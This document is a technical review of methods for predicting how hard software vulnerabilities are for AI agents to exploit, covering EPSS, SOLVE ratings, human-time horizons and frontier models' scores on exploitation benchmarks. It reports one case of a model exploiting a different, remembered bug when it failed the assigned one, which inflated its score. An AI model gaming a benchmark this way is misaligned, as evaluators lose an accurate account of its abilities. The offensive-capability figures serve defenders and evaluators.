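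Lists of exploited vulnerabilities differ depending on who compiles them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck saw attackers target 61 of them on its decoy machines, but only 12 of those 61 were in the better-known catalogue of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Garrity also found that a large rise in exploited CVEs from 2024 coincided with three WordPress security companies assigning far more CVE numbers to plugin flaws, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that plugins became easier to attack.

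EPSS is also of limited use to a maintainer deciding which unreleased fix to ship first, because it scores only published CVEs and many of the bugs being fixed won't have one yet.

### Expected Exploitability

An older forecast has a target closer to how difficult a vulnerability is to exploit. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) predicted whether anyone would develop a functional exploit, meaning one that achieves the vulnerability's full security impact. It deliberately left out whether attackers would use the exploit.

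The researchers collected 103,137 vulnerabilities published between 1999 and March 2020. They found evidence of a functional exploit within a year of disclosure for 32,093 of them, in sources such as commercial attack tools and records of real attacks. They trained a neural network on vulnerability descriptions, technical write-ups and public proofs of concept. To imitate real forecasting, they tested it on vulnerabilities newer than those in its training data and retrained it every six months.

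Thirty days after disclosure, at a cutoff that caught 60% of the bugs with functional exploits, 86% of the network's positive predictions were correct. The figure was 49% for the next-best method, which used Twitter discussions, and no higher for an early version of EPSS that the researchers had retrained for the task.

The most interesting result for predicting difficulty is that the structure of a proof of concept's code strongly predicted exploitation, even though the existence of a proof of concept was only a weak predictor. Using features of the code alone, the network reached 93% precision at a cutoff that caught half of the exploited bugs. Suciu and colleagues reason that every exploit has to trigger the flaw, so a complicated trigger suggests a complicated exploit. A researcher could also measure how complicated the triggers are in ExploitGym, where every task comes with a triggering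 input.

This is less promising than it looks, for two reasons. A proof of concept may also be long because its author has already written part of the exploit, which would make the remaining work easier. And some of the "proofs of concept" were finished exploits. Of the vulnerabilities with proofs of concept written in Ruby, 92% had functional exploits, largely because the attack tool Metasploit stores its exploits in that language. The network was therefore partly detecting existing exploits, which helps defenders but doesn't help predict which new bugs an agent can exploit.

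Early predictions were also much less accurate. On the day of disclosure, a typical bug with no known exploit ranked above 44% of the bugs that had one or would later get one. Ten days later, after more write-ups and code had appeared, it ranked above only 14%.

Suciu and colleagues also addressed the problem that a bug without a known exploit may still be exploitable, which affects ExploitGym too. Someone may have kept an exploit secret, or the sources may not cover that kind of software. To measure the effect, they relabelled every cross-site scripting bug in the training data as unexploited. At a cutoff that caught 80% of exploited bugs, precision fell from 83% to 58%. It recovered to 75% when they reduced the penalty for predicting an exploit for a bug in the affected class. This correction requires knowing which class has unreliable labels and roughly how unreliable they are. Nobody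 knows how unreliable the labels are for ExploitGym's unexploited bugs.

Even with perfect labels, Expected Exploitability would reflect people's interest in the software as well as the difficulty of exploiting the bug. People in 1999–2020 wrote exploits for software that interested them, so an easy bug in an obscure program could go without one. Unlike an item response model, the method also gives each bug a single probability rather than one for each agent.

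Later work has moved towards judging exploits that already exist. In *AEAS*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used language models to rate how usable public exploit code is. They checked more than 600 candidate exploits for 47 vulnerabilities by hand, and only 51.4% achieved their intended effect. A count of public exploits would therefore greatly overstate how many work, but rating existing code doesn't measure whether an agent could write its own.

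### Language models as forecasters

Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* tested whether language models could replace EPSS. The company gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 the public records of 50,000 CVEs and asked for the probability that attackers would exploit each one within 30 days. It then calculated how many exploited bugs a defender would fix by following each forecast, if the defender could fix only 10% of all CVEs:

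| Forecast | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 | About 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 | About 35% |
| EPSS | 80% |
| Empirical Security's own Global model | 95% |

Choosing bugs at random would give 10%, so the language models had some skill, though not much. Scoring the sample cost $2,400. The company estimates that scoring 250,000 CVEs every hour would cost $288,000 a day, while EPSS is free.

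Empirical Security has a commercial interest in this result, since it runs EPSS and sells the model that ranked first, but it has released the agent and the scores so others can check the work. The bigger problem is that EPSS learns from records of real attacks, while the language models were given only a public description of each bug. They were also cheap models even by 2025 standards, and current ones with access to the same attack data might do much better.

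Errors in the other direction are also possible. A language model's training data may include reports of an attack, in which case the model is recalling the attack rather than forecasting it. Ullah and colleagues, who reviewed 23 studies, warn that tests on bugs from a single period can't rule this out.

A language model that perfectly predicted which bugs agents can exploit could still do badly at forecasting exploitation in the wild, because attackers ignore most of those bugs.

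### Low scores and the base rate

Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026), a press release, argues that EPSS misses the bugs AI can exploit. The company's agents produced working exploits for 2,183 of 3,029 CVEs (72%), with a median cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes. Of the bugs they exploited, 73% had an EPSS score below 0.25, and 89% were absent from CISA's catalogue. The company concludes that its agents most easily exploited the bugs that defenders would ignore if they followed existing metrics. Quantro sells AI-based risk management, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

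The 73% means little without the base rate, which is the share of all 3,029 tested bugs that scored below 0.25. The press release doesn't give it. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on it:

| Share of all tested bugs with EPSS below 0.25 | Agents' success rate on those bugs | Success rate on bugs at 0.25 or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 88% | 49% |
| 73% | 72% | 72% |
| 80% | 66% | 97% |

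All three rows are consistent with Quantro's figures. In the first, agents do best on bugs with low EPSS scores, as the company suggests. In the second, EPSS is unrelated to their success, and in the third, they do best on the bugs that EPSS rates as most likely to be exploited. Quantro has published its data for each CVE, so it should be easy to check which row is correct.

Low EPSS scores are normal even among severe bugs. In one 2026 dataset, about 95% of the roughly 3,700 CVEs with CVSS scores of 9 or more had EPSS scores below 0.05, according to Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026). By comparison, a 73% share below 0.25 is surprisingly low. At least 19% of the bugs Quantro tested must have scored 0.25 or above, so its sample probably contained far more high-scoring bugs than a random sample would.

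Quantro's agents exploited about 1,600 bugs with EPSS scores below 0.25, so defenders shouldn't treat a low score as evidence that AI can't exploit a bug.

*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) reports the base rate that Quantro's press release lacks. Shaikh tested a team of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 603 CVEs from the CVE-Genie collection, excluding memory-corruption bugs in C and C++. Of the 409 bugs that the agents exploited, 95.1% had EPSS scores below 0.1, but so did 94.7% of all the bugs tested, so the first figure is not evidence that EPSS failed. The agents exploited 68.1% of the bugs that scored below 0.1 and 62.5% of those that scored above it. Only 32 bugs were in the higher group, so the 95% interval for its success rate is 45% to 77%, and the two rates could easily be the same.

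Shaikh concludes that EPSS does not predict how far exploitation gets, but his results are weak evidence for this. The agents built a small application around each vulnerable package, without defences such as logins and firewalls, and attacked that instead of the original software. They failed to build or deploy the application for 179 bugs and failed to exploit only 15 of the other 424, so over 90% of the failures came from building or deploying the target. The success rates therefore mostly reflect whether an agent could set up a test application, which EPSS isn't meant to predict.

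The standard for success was also low, since agents only had to trigger the flaw. A better test would compare EPSS scores with agents' success on the original software, using tasks that agents fail more often because the exploit is hard.

### Attacks on bugs that AI discovered

In July 2026, Garrity reported that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, or 1.3%. The vulnerabilities came from a Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative database and a set of CVEs credited to Anthropic. Garrity compares this rate with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of the year and concludes that AI-discovered bugs are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

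The two rates measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of bugs on the AI list, which is fixed, that attackers have exploited so far. The 1.4% is the number of bugs newly listed as exploited in those six months divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period, although many of the exploited bugs were older. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495 exploited bugs (30%) had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation. Without those, the overall rate would be about 1.0%. The AI list has only 14 exploited bugs, so the 95% interval for its rate is 0.8% to 2.2%, and there is still no clear difference between the two rates.

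The finding is reasonable evidence that AI-discovered bugs had not led to a wave of attacks by mid-2026. It doesn't show that those bugs are hard to exploit, because many had been public for only a few months, and private reporting gives maintainers a chance to fix bugs before attackers know about them. The prediction problem also covers bugs that AI can exploit but didn't discover, which the finding leaves out.

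Agents may be able to exploit far more bugs than attackers use. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 bugs in Linux alone, nearly twice the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited across all kinds of software in half a year.

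## Expert ratings and human solving times

A specialist who has studied a bug can judge directly how hard an exploit is to write, which neither CVSS nor EPSS measures. In 2025, Irregular published SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits), a rubric for such judgements. Other researchers measure difficulty by the time people need to solve a task. Both approaches measure difficulty for people, so they can predict agents' results only if agents struggle with the same tasks.

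### What goes into a SOLVE score

An expert gives a SOLVE score to a complete challenge, which includes the software, the goal and the information the solver receives. The same flaw can make an easy challenge or a hard one, depending for example on whether the program's defences are on. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, nobody can score a CVE without that context. The rater fills in 11 sub-scores:

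| Component | Sub-scores |
| --- | --- |
| Code analysis | Readability, complexity and length of the code, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | Complexity of the flaw, number of bug classes involved, and whether the flaw sits in one function or depends on several programs |
| Exploit development | Complexity of the exploit's main logic, number of techniques, and complexity of the code that delivers the exploit |
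| Expert knowledge | Level of specialist knowledge required, for example in cryptography |

Formulas turn these into four component scores from 0 to 10 and then into an overall score. Irregular labels scores below 4 Easy, 4 to 6.9 Medium, 7 to 8.9 Hard, and 9 or above Expert.

The overall score is close to that of the hardest component. Irregular calls the rule a variation of a "smooth maximum". It published an explicit formula in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which extends the rubric to multi-stage attacks, and Irregular says that both systems combine scores in the same way. For four components a, b, c and d, the formula is:

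score = ln(eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ − 3)

Subtracting 3 makes components with a score of zero add nothing. Suppose a challenge scores 4 for code analysis, 2 for discovery, 8 for exploit development and 5 for expert knowledge. The average is 4.75, but the formula gives 8.1. In effect, the formula treats each extra point as multiplying the work by about 2.7, adds up the work, and converts the total back into points. The hardest component therefore accounts for most of the total.

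In Fischer's explanatory model, by contrast, each feature adds its full weight to the difficulty. Under SOLVE's rule, raising the discovery score in the example from 2 to 6 would raise the total only from 8.1 to 8.2. ExploitBench's results are compatible with a rule like SOLVE's, since the V8 sandbox stopped Mythos Preview on more bugs than all the other steps combined. But nobody appears to have tested which rule fits agents' results better.

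Of the published rubrics, SOLVE comes closest to measuring the features that might explain exploitation. Its technique count includes getting past memory-safety defences and winning race conditions, so a bug behind three defences can score higher than a bug behind one, while CVSS gives both the same complexity rating. SOLVE covers the other two predictors less directly, because it counts bug classes without recording which ones, and primitive steps affect the score only by making the exploit more complex. For benchmarks like ExploitGym, where the agent starts with an input that triggers the bug, SOLVE's exploit development component would probably be more useful than the overall score.

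### Testing SOLVE on a hacking competition

Irregular tested the rubric on DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian capture-the-flag competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It scored 16 challenges of widely varying difficulty and compared the scores with three other measures. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The intervals are approximate and follow from the sample size:

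| Compared with the SOLVE score | R² | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty stated by the challenge's authors | 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| Number of teams that solved it (log scale) | 0.83 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| Time until the first team solved it (log scale) | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.90 |

These are good results for a rubric that doesn't require anyone to attempt the challenge. The R² between the number of teams and the first solve time was only 0.88, so no rating could be expected to do much better. However, Irregular describes SOLVE as comparable to the authors' own labels, which are single words such as "Easy". The test therefore doesn't show that 11 sub-scores predict difficulty better than one word from someone who knows the challenge. Unlike the labels, the sub-scores show where the difficulty lies and can be compared across competitions.

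The wide range of challenges also raised SOLVE's R² with the number of teams. If the scores had been only 30% as spread out, the expected R² would have been about 0.31 instead of 0.83. Most exploitation benchmarks leave out beginners' puzzles, so SOLVE would probably predict less of the variation within those benchmarks.

Irregular acknowledges that different experts may score the same challenge differently, but neither SOLVE post reports how often raters agree. Irregular's newer rubric describes what each score means in practice, and a colleague reviews the scores before a new scenario is used. Irregular also warns that difficulty may differ significantly between people and models. The competition can't test this because all the solvers were human teams.

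### Models and the hard tier

Irregular's own tests of models provide some evidence on this. The company uses SOLVE to build challenges, which it keeps private so that models can't learn the solutions in training. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the leading models scored near zero on the hard tier until mid-2025, while steadily improving on the easy and medium tiers. By late autumn 2025, they solved roughly 60% of the hard tier.

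The tiers were therefore in the right order for models as well as people, at least until mid-2025. But you can't tell from the order which tiers a new model can solve. In mid-2025, an evaluator could reasonably have taken "hard" to mean "beyond current models", and within about six months this would have been badly wrong.

The speed of the change is also hard to explain with a single ability scale. If "near zero" means 2%, the rise to 60% is a gain of 4.3 logits, which would take a task from a 50% success rate to 99%. Irregular calls the improvement on the easier tiers steady, so the hard tasks may have shared an obstacle that models learned to overcome. Each point on Irregular's curves also averages several models, and the scaffolds changed between tests, so better tools could account for part of the jump.

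These challenges have since become too easy to show which of the best models are better at exploitation. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on the vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Rating a challenge before anyone has solved it

A SOLVE rater has to know the bugs and how the intended solution works. The challenges in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* use real systems with no planted flaw or known route to the goal, so raters can't know either. They instead predict difficulty from properties such as the programming language, how closely other researchers have examined the code, the attacker's starting privileges, the strength of the defences and the likely number of steps.

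This is close to the prediction a defender needs, and so far it has worked only partly:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | Cannot be calculated |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the ratings separated the Elite challenges from the rest but didn't distinguish Easy, Medium and Hard.

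The uneven gains suggest that the Medium and Hard bands each contain very different challenges. A better model gains little on challenges that were already easy or that have no solution, and raters can't rule out that a challenge is unsolvable unless they know a solution. Irregular expects individual predictions to be inaccurate, so it adjusts the difficulty estimates afterwards using models' solutions and partial progress. This should improve the estimates, but they are no longer predictions once they depend on the models' results.

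SOLVE did much better in the DownUnderCTF test, but the missing solutions may not be the only reason. That test also involved people instead of models, and puzzles designed to be solvable.

### First solve times

Capture-the-flag competitions record when the first team solves each challenge, which provides a measure of difficulty without extra work. Across the 40 competition challenges in Cybench, these times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They predicted well which challenges early agents could solve. In 2024, Cybench reported that agents working without step-by-step guidance solved only challenges with first solve times of up to 11 minutes. By November 2025, the best reported score was 82%, according to Irregular, although some developers tested only a subset of the challenges.

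Human solving times depend on more than a challenge's difficulty. Irregular points out that teams choose which challenge to start with, may be asleep when one opens, and sometimes spend much of the time waiting for a long computation to finish.

A first solve time also depends on how many teams compete, because it measures the fastest team rather than a typical one. Suppose a typical team needs four hours for a challenge, and about two thirds of teams take between two and eight hours. The fastest of 100 teams would need about 42 minutes and the fastest of 1,000 about 25, so the same challenge would look harder in the smaller competition.

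### From solving times to time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, popularised the use of human time to measure what agents can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

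The horizon is the human solving time at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6. Its chance of success is 50% on one-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks that take people about 12 minutes, so a reported horizon depends heavily on the success rate it refers to.

This is an item response model that uses the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, so it assumes that all tasks with the same human time are equally hard for an agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) drops that assumption. It fits an explanatory IRT model with human time and task family as features, and adds error terms for individual tasks and families. The model also gives less weight to repeated runs by the same agent on the same task, since they carry overlapping information.

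Three groups have estimated horizons for security tasks:

| Study | Human times | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peters, 2025 | First solve times for 40 tasks, estimates for most of the other 512 | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Ten professionals took part | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI, 2026 | Measured for over a third of tasks, estimated for the rest | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026 |

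*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) relied most heavily on estimates. Only Cybench's 40 tasks, 7% of the total, had times from a real competition. Peters, a software engineer, estimated most of the other times with help from a language model, relying on it more for longer tasks. When a reader objected that first solve times come from the fastest team, Peters agreed that this could be a major reason the 6-minute horizon was so far below METR's figure of about an hour for software engineering.

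Peters and Jack Payne later planned to pay a security expert for better estimates and to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym. According to a summary of the newsletter *Import AI 452*, the Lyptus study includes both, along with Peters' original five collections, so it appears to continue the same project. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and ten security professionals, but not how many solving times were measured and how many were estimated. The three-hour horizon is for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and is longer when the agent has a larger token budget.

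Going from six minutes to three hours is a thirtyfold increase, which would take about 28 months at Lyptus's doubling time. The best models in the two studies came out less than a year apart. Unless progress was much faster than the fitted trend, most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks, human solving times, scaffolds and budgets.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* has the largest stated share of measured times, but little evidence on the long tasks that matter most. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't measure how much further either model's horizon extends. The trend estimates are also unstable. AISI estimated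 a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and both models then did much better than the newer trend predicted.

### Does human time track latent difficulty?

The usefulness of a horizon depends on how well human time tracks difficulty for agents. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fitting a two-parameter IRT model to AI models' successes and failures on several benchmarks, without using human times, and then comparing the resulting difficulties with how long people take.

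On METR's 170 tasks, difficulty had an R² of 0.81 with the logarithm of human solving time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much time. The relationship is strong, but the tasks range from single-step computer operations to AI research projects, and such a wide range makes a high R² easier to achieve.

The relationship was weaker for security tasks. Liu and colleagues used the METR tasks to convert Cybench difficulties into predicted human times, which had an R² of 0.45 with the first solve times, although 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual time. Both figures make sense if most of the tasks took similar amounts of time, since small errors then lower R² more. The researchers left out every task that no model solved because its difficulty estimate would be unreliable, and this presumably removed many of the longest tasks. First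 solve times are also a noisy measure, so the R² with typical human times could be higher than 0.45.

Liu and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate from the task descriptions how long humans would take. On Cybench, both models consistently overestimated the times but got the general order of the tasks right. Someone deciding which bugs to fix first mainly needs the order, so model estimates may be a cheap alternative to expert ratings. They may work less well for real bugs, because public reports often leave out details that affect difficulty, while competition task descriptions are usually written for people who will solve them.

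Human solving time predicts difficulty for agents less well when agents struggle with steps that people find easy. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office-style computer work, 76.3% of the tasks that take people longest were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the quickest. The researchers attribute the agents' trouble with quick tasks to the difficulty of seeing and using a screen. Security tasks can have similar obstacles. Logging in to a website takes a person seconds, but in the 2025 study of web vulnerabilities by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, trouble logging in was the main reason an agent failed to trigger SQL injection bugs.

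### What expert knowledge adds and costs

Expert ratings contain information that CVSS leaves out. SOLVE raters could distinguish a bug that takes one simple request to exploit from a bug that takes several techniques, even if both have a CVSS score of 9.8. Human solving times could also distinguish them, in a unit that non-specialists understand. No published study has compared SOLVE and CVSS on the same agent results, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

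Both measures take much more work than a CVSS score. A SOLVE rater has to study the challenge and its solution first, which Irregular acknowledges limits how many challenges anyone can rate. Measuring a human solving time requires an expert to complete the task. Neither measure is available for bugs that nobody has exploited, which are the ones defenders most need predictions for.

SOLVE is therefore better suited to designing benchmarks and interpreting their results than to deciding which fixes to release first. An evaluator who has a working exploit for each task could use the sub-scores as features in an explanatory IRT model to learn which kinds of difficulty most affect agents' success. The fitted weights might then help predict how hard new bugs are for agents to exploit, if raters could estimate the sub-scores accurately enough without a solution.

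ExploitBench would be a reasonable place to start, since agents have now exploited all 41 of its bugs. Raters who hadn't seen the earlier results could study the exploits and score each bug. They could then check whether the scores explain which 18 bugs Mythos Preview exploited in the standard runs. With only 41 bugs, though, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7.

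## Whether difficulty stays the same across models and budgets

A defender in December who uses difficulties fitted to May's agents is assuming that the order of bugs from easiest to hardest has stayed roughly the same. If newer agents are better overall but still find the same bugs hardest, only the ability estimates need updating. But if they struggle with different bugs, the old difficulties will be misleading, however precisely they were estimated.

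In ExploitGym, the bugs that weaker agents exploited were also easier for stronger agents. The five weaker agents exploited 61 bugs between them. Mythos Preview exploited 54 of those 61 (89%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 47 (77%), compared with 12% and 9% of the other 837. But both leading agents had most of their successes among those 837 bugs, which can't be ranked by the weaker agents' results because none of the weaker agents exploited any of them.

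### Bugs that are harder for one agent than another

In exam research, a question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A maths question about cricket scores, for example, may be harder for students who have never watched cricket, even if they are just as good at maths. A difference in success rates doesn't prove DIF, because one group may be better overall. Suppose agent A is one logit better than agent B across a whole benchmark. On a bug that B exploits half the time, A should succeed 73% of the time. If A succeeds only 30% of the time, the bug shows DIF.

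Exam boards check for DIF by comparing hundreds of students with similar total scores. ExploitGym gives each agent one attempt per bug, which is too few to detect DIF in any single bug. Even if the Rasch model were exactly right, B would succeed and A would fail in 13% of paired attempts. Distinguishing a 50% chance of success from a 20% chance takes about 20 attempts, or roughly $700 per bug at GPT-5.5's average cost.

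DIF is easier to detect in a group of bugs than in a single bug. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel and worse on everything else, by more than luck can explain. Relative to the other software, kernel bugs were about 1.1 logits harder for Mythos Preview than for GPT-5.5, with each model in its own scaffold. The Educational Testing Service, which runs many American exams, generally treats a difference of more than about 0.64 logits as large.

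### How much disagreement luck can produce

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 186 bugs between them. Both exploited 91, Mythos Preview exploited 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview did not. Weaker agents exploited only 10 of those 66 and 3 of those 29. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two models use qualitatively different strategies or reasoning.

The overlap is weak evidence for this, because two identical agents would also disagree if each had a single attempt. The table shows how often, if both have the same chance of exploiting every bug:

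| Chance of success per attempt | Share of exploited bugs that both agents exploit | Share that only one exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |

The two leading agents each exploited 49% of their 186 bugs, so two copies of one agent would overlap about as much as these two did if each copy had a 67% chance on every bug it was able to exploit. A 67% chance is plausible, since Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the ExploitBench bugs it exploited. However, those runs had V8's defences on, and results may vary less between runs with the defences off.

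Identical agents would split the disagreements about evenly, but the actual split is 66 to 29. A single ability scale can account for that if Mythos Preview is about 0.8 logits better. The totals are compatible with one scale and a lot of luck, but they don't rule out DIF, since the kernel results show that an overall total can hide it.

ExploitBench provides a more direct measure of luck because Mythos Preview went through all 41 bugs twice, once in the standard runs and once with coaching. It reached code execution on 18 bugs in the standard runs and 16 in the coached ones. Cheng and colleagues put the combined total at 21, so it must have exploited 13 bugs in both, five only in the standard runs and three only with coaching. It therefore succeeded both times on only 62% of those 21 bugs, even with three attempts per bug each time.

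### Time and token budgets

Extra time helped Mythos Preview far more than Opus 4.6. In a separate run with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours and 204 after six, and was still gaining. Opus 4.6 levelled off within half an hour and went from 15 successes to 16 over the last four hours. Mythos Preview's gain was about 0.6 logits. If the longer limit had made every bug easier by that amount, Opus 4.6 would have finished with about 26 successes. An evaluator therefore can't convert two-hour difficulties into six-hour ones by subtracting a constant.

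A longer time limit can also change which bugs are harder than others. Suppose one bug takes three hours of routine work that an agent nearly always completes. Another requires an idea that the agent has within the first half hour in 40% of attempts and never has in the rest. With a two-hour limit, the first bug looks impossible and the second moderately hard, but with a six-hour limit the first is easier than the second.

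Mythos Preview had 157 successes in the main two-hour test, 30 more than in the first two hours of the six-hour run. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, even if the two runs had as few successes in common as the published totals allow. The model may have responded more slowly during the longer run, or something else in the set-up may have changed. The gap is about 0.25 logits, over two fifths of the gain from the extra four hours.

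GPT-5.5 hit the two-hour limit more often than Mythos Preview, so it might also have benefited from more time. Wang and colleagues didn't give it a six-hour run because of the cost. The difference between the two agents could be smaller with a longer limit.

In the Lyptus Research study, a larger token budget raised the estimated human-time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress.

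The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to time or turns. Lee and Brumley argue that the 300-turn limit didn't hold back the public models on ExploitBench, because failed runs didn't cluster at the limit. It did hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about twice as high on recent V8 bugs in runs that hit fewer limits. Yet OpenAI reports in its GPT-6 Astra announcement that removing ExploitGym's six-hour limit made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model works quickly.

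Treating every combination of model, scaffold and budget as a separate agent is the safest approach, but it leaves fewer results for each agent.

### Coaching and scaffolds

The coached runs on ExploitBench added reminders to submit work, keep going or wrap up. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs, without and with coaching:

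| Model | Triggered the bug | Engine-level primitives | General primitives | Code execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The other four models' counts changed by three bugs or fewer at every stage.

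GPT-5.5's improvement is probably real, because switching to OpenAI's Codex CLI had a similar effect. In Codex CLI, the model also reached code execution on one bug, which it never did in the standard or coached runs. Difficulty estimates fitted to the standard runs would therefore overstate how hard some bugs are for GPT-5.5 in the product people use.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses may have little to do with coaching. Failures in the connection to the model roughly tripled in its coached runs and ended many of them early. Gemini didn't reach the vulnerable code on 12 bugs, although the patch shows where that code is. A difficulty model that counted runs cut short by these technical faults as ordinary failures would overestimate how hard the bugs are.

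Lee and Brumley describe Mythos Preview's code-execution result as a slight drop, but chance could easily explain a loss of five bugs and a gain of three. The model's count for general primitives rose by six, so whether coaching seems to help depends on whether the evaluator scores complete exploits or partial progress.

A statistical model that gives each scaffold a single ability bonus, as Ge and colleagues did for coding agents, would fit these results poorly. A bonus estimated from GPT-5.5 would be too large for Opus 4.7, which built engine-level primitives on 12 bugs with or without coaching.

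### Bugs that models may remember

A bug can be easy for a model to exploit because the model's training data included a public exploit or write-up. Evaluators call this contamination. It is a form of DIF, since the bug would be harder for an equally capable model that was not trained on that text.

Lee and Brumley acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation, since the ExploitBench bugs are public. They saw models recall general techniques, as a human specialist would, but did not see them reproduce known exploits word for word. Their grader rejects copied addresses, but a memorised exploit that computes the addresses itself would still pass.

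OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned bug, then recalled a different one and used it to reach code execution. ExploitBench doesn't check which bug an agent used to reach code execution, so a perfect score doesn't prove that all 41 assigned bugs are exploitable.

GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on bugs disclosed after its training data ends, which better measures what it can do without remembering the bug than its original score of 100%. But the drop overstates the effect of memory because the two scores measure different things. The original score takes the best of five attempts and counts partial progress. The newer one measures how often the model reaches code execution, and it must be an average over several attempts because 39% of 20 bugs is 7.8. Some of the newer bugs may also be impossible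 to exploit.

Agents can sometimes exploit a bug without having seen it in training. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 turned a harmless-looking V8 crash into code execution, and the bug was reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ends.

An explanatory model could estimate the effect of memory with a column that records whether each bug became public before each agent's training data ends. The value would differ between agents for the same bug, which helps separate memory from difficulty. Without this column, a model fitted to old bugs would probably overestimate agents' chances on new ones, though for a defender that is less dangerous than underestimating them.

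### What scores since May imply

Most of the newer scores come from OpenAI's September comparison. GPT-6 Cyber's is from November:

| Model | ExploitBench (original 41 bugs) | ExploitGym |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not reported | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not reported | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not reported | 48.5% |

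The two Fable scores come from the Mythos versions of those models, which have fewer safeguards. The table doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, whose cybersecurity evaluations are in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

All six ExploitGym scores are above the 17.5% that Mythos Preview scored in May, but OpenAI's version of the test has 29 fewer tasks, keeps the agent offline throughout and limits tokens instead of time. The missing tasks can't explain the rise, because Mythos Preview would have scored only 18.1% on the rest even if it had failed all 29. The changes in set-up could matter more. CyberMaterial reports 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version of a model that scored 13.4% in May, but doesn't give the test settings.

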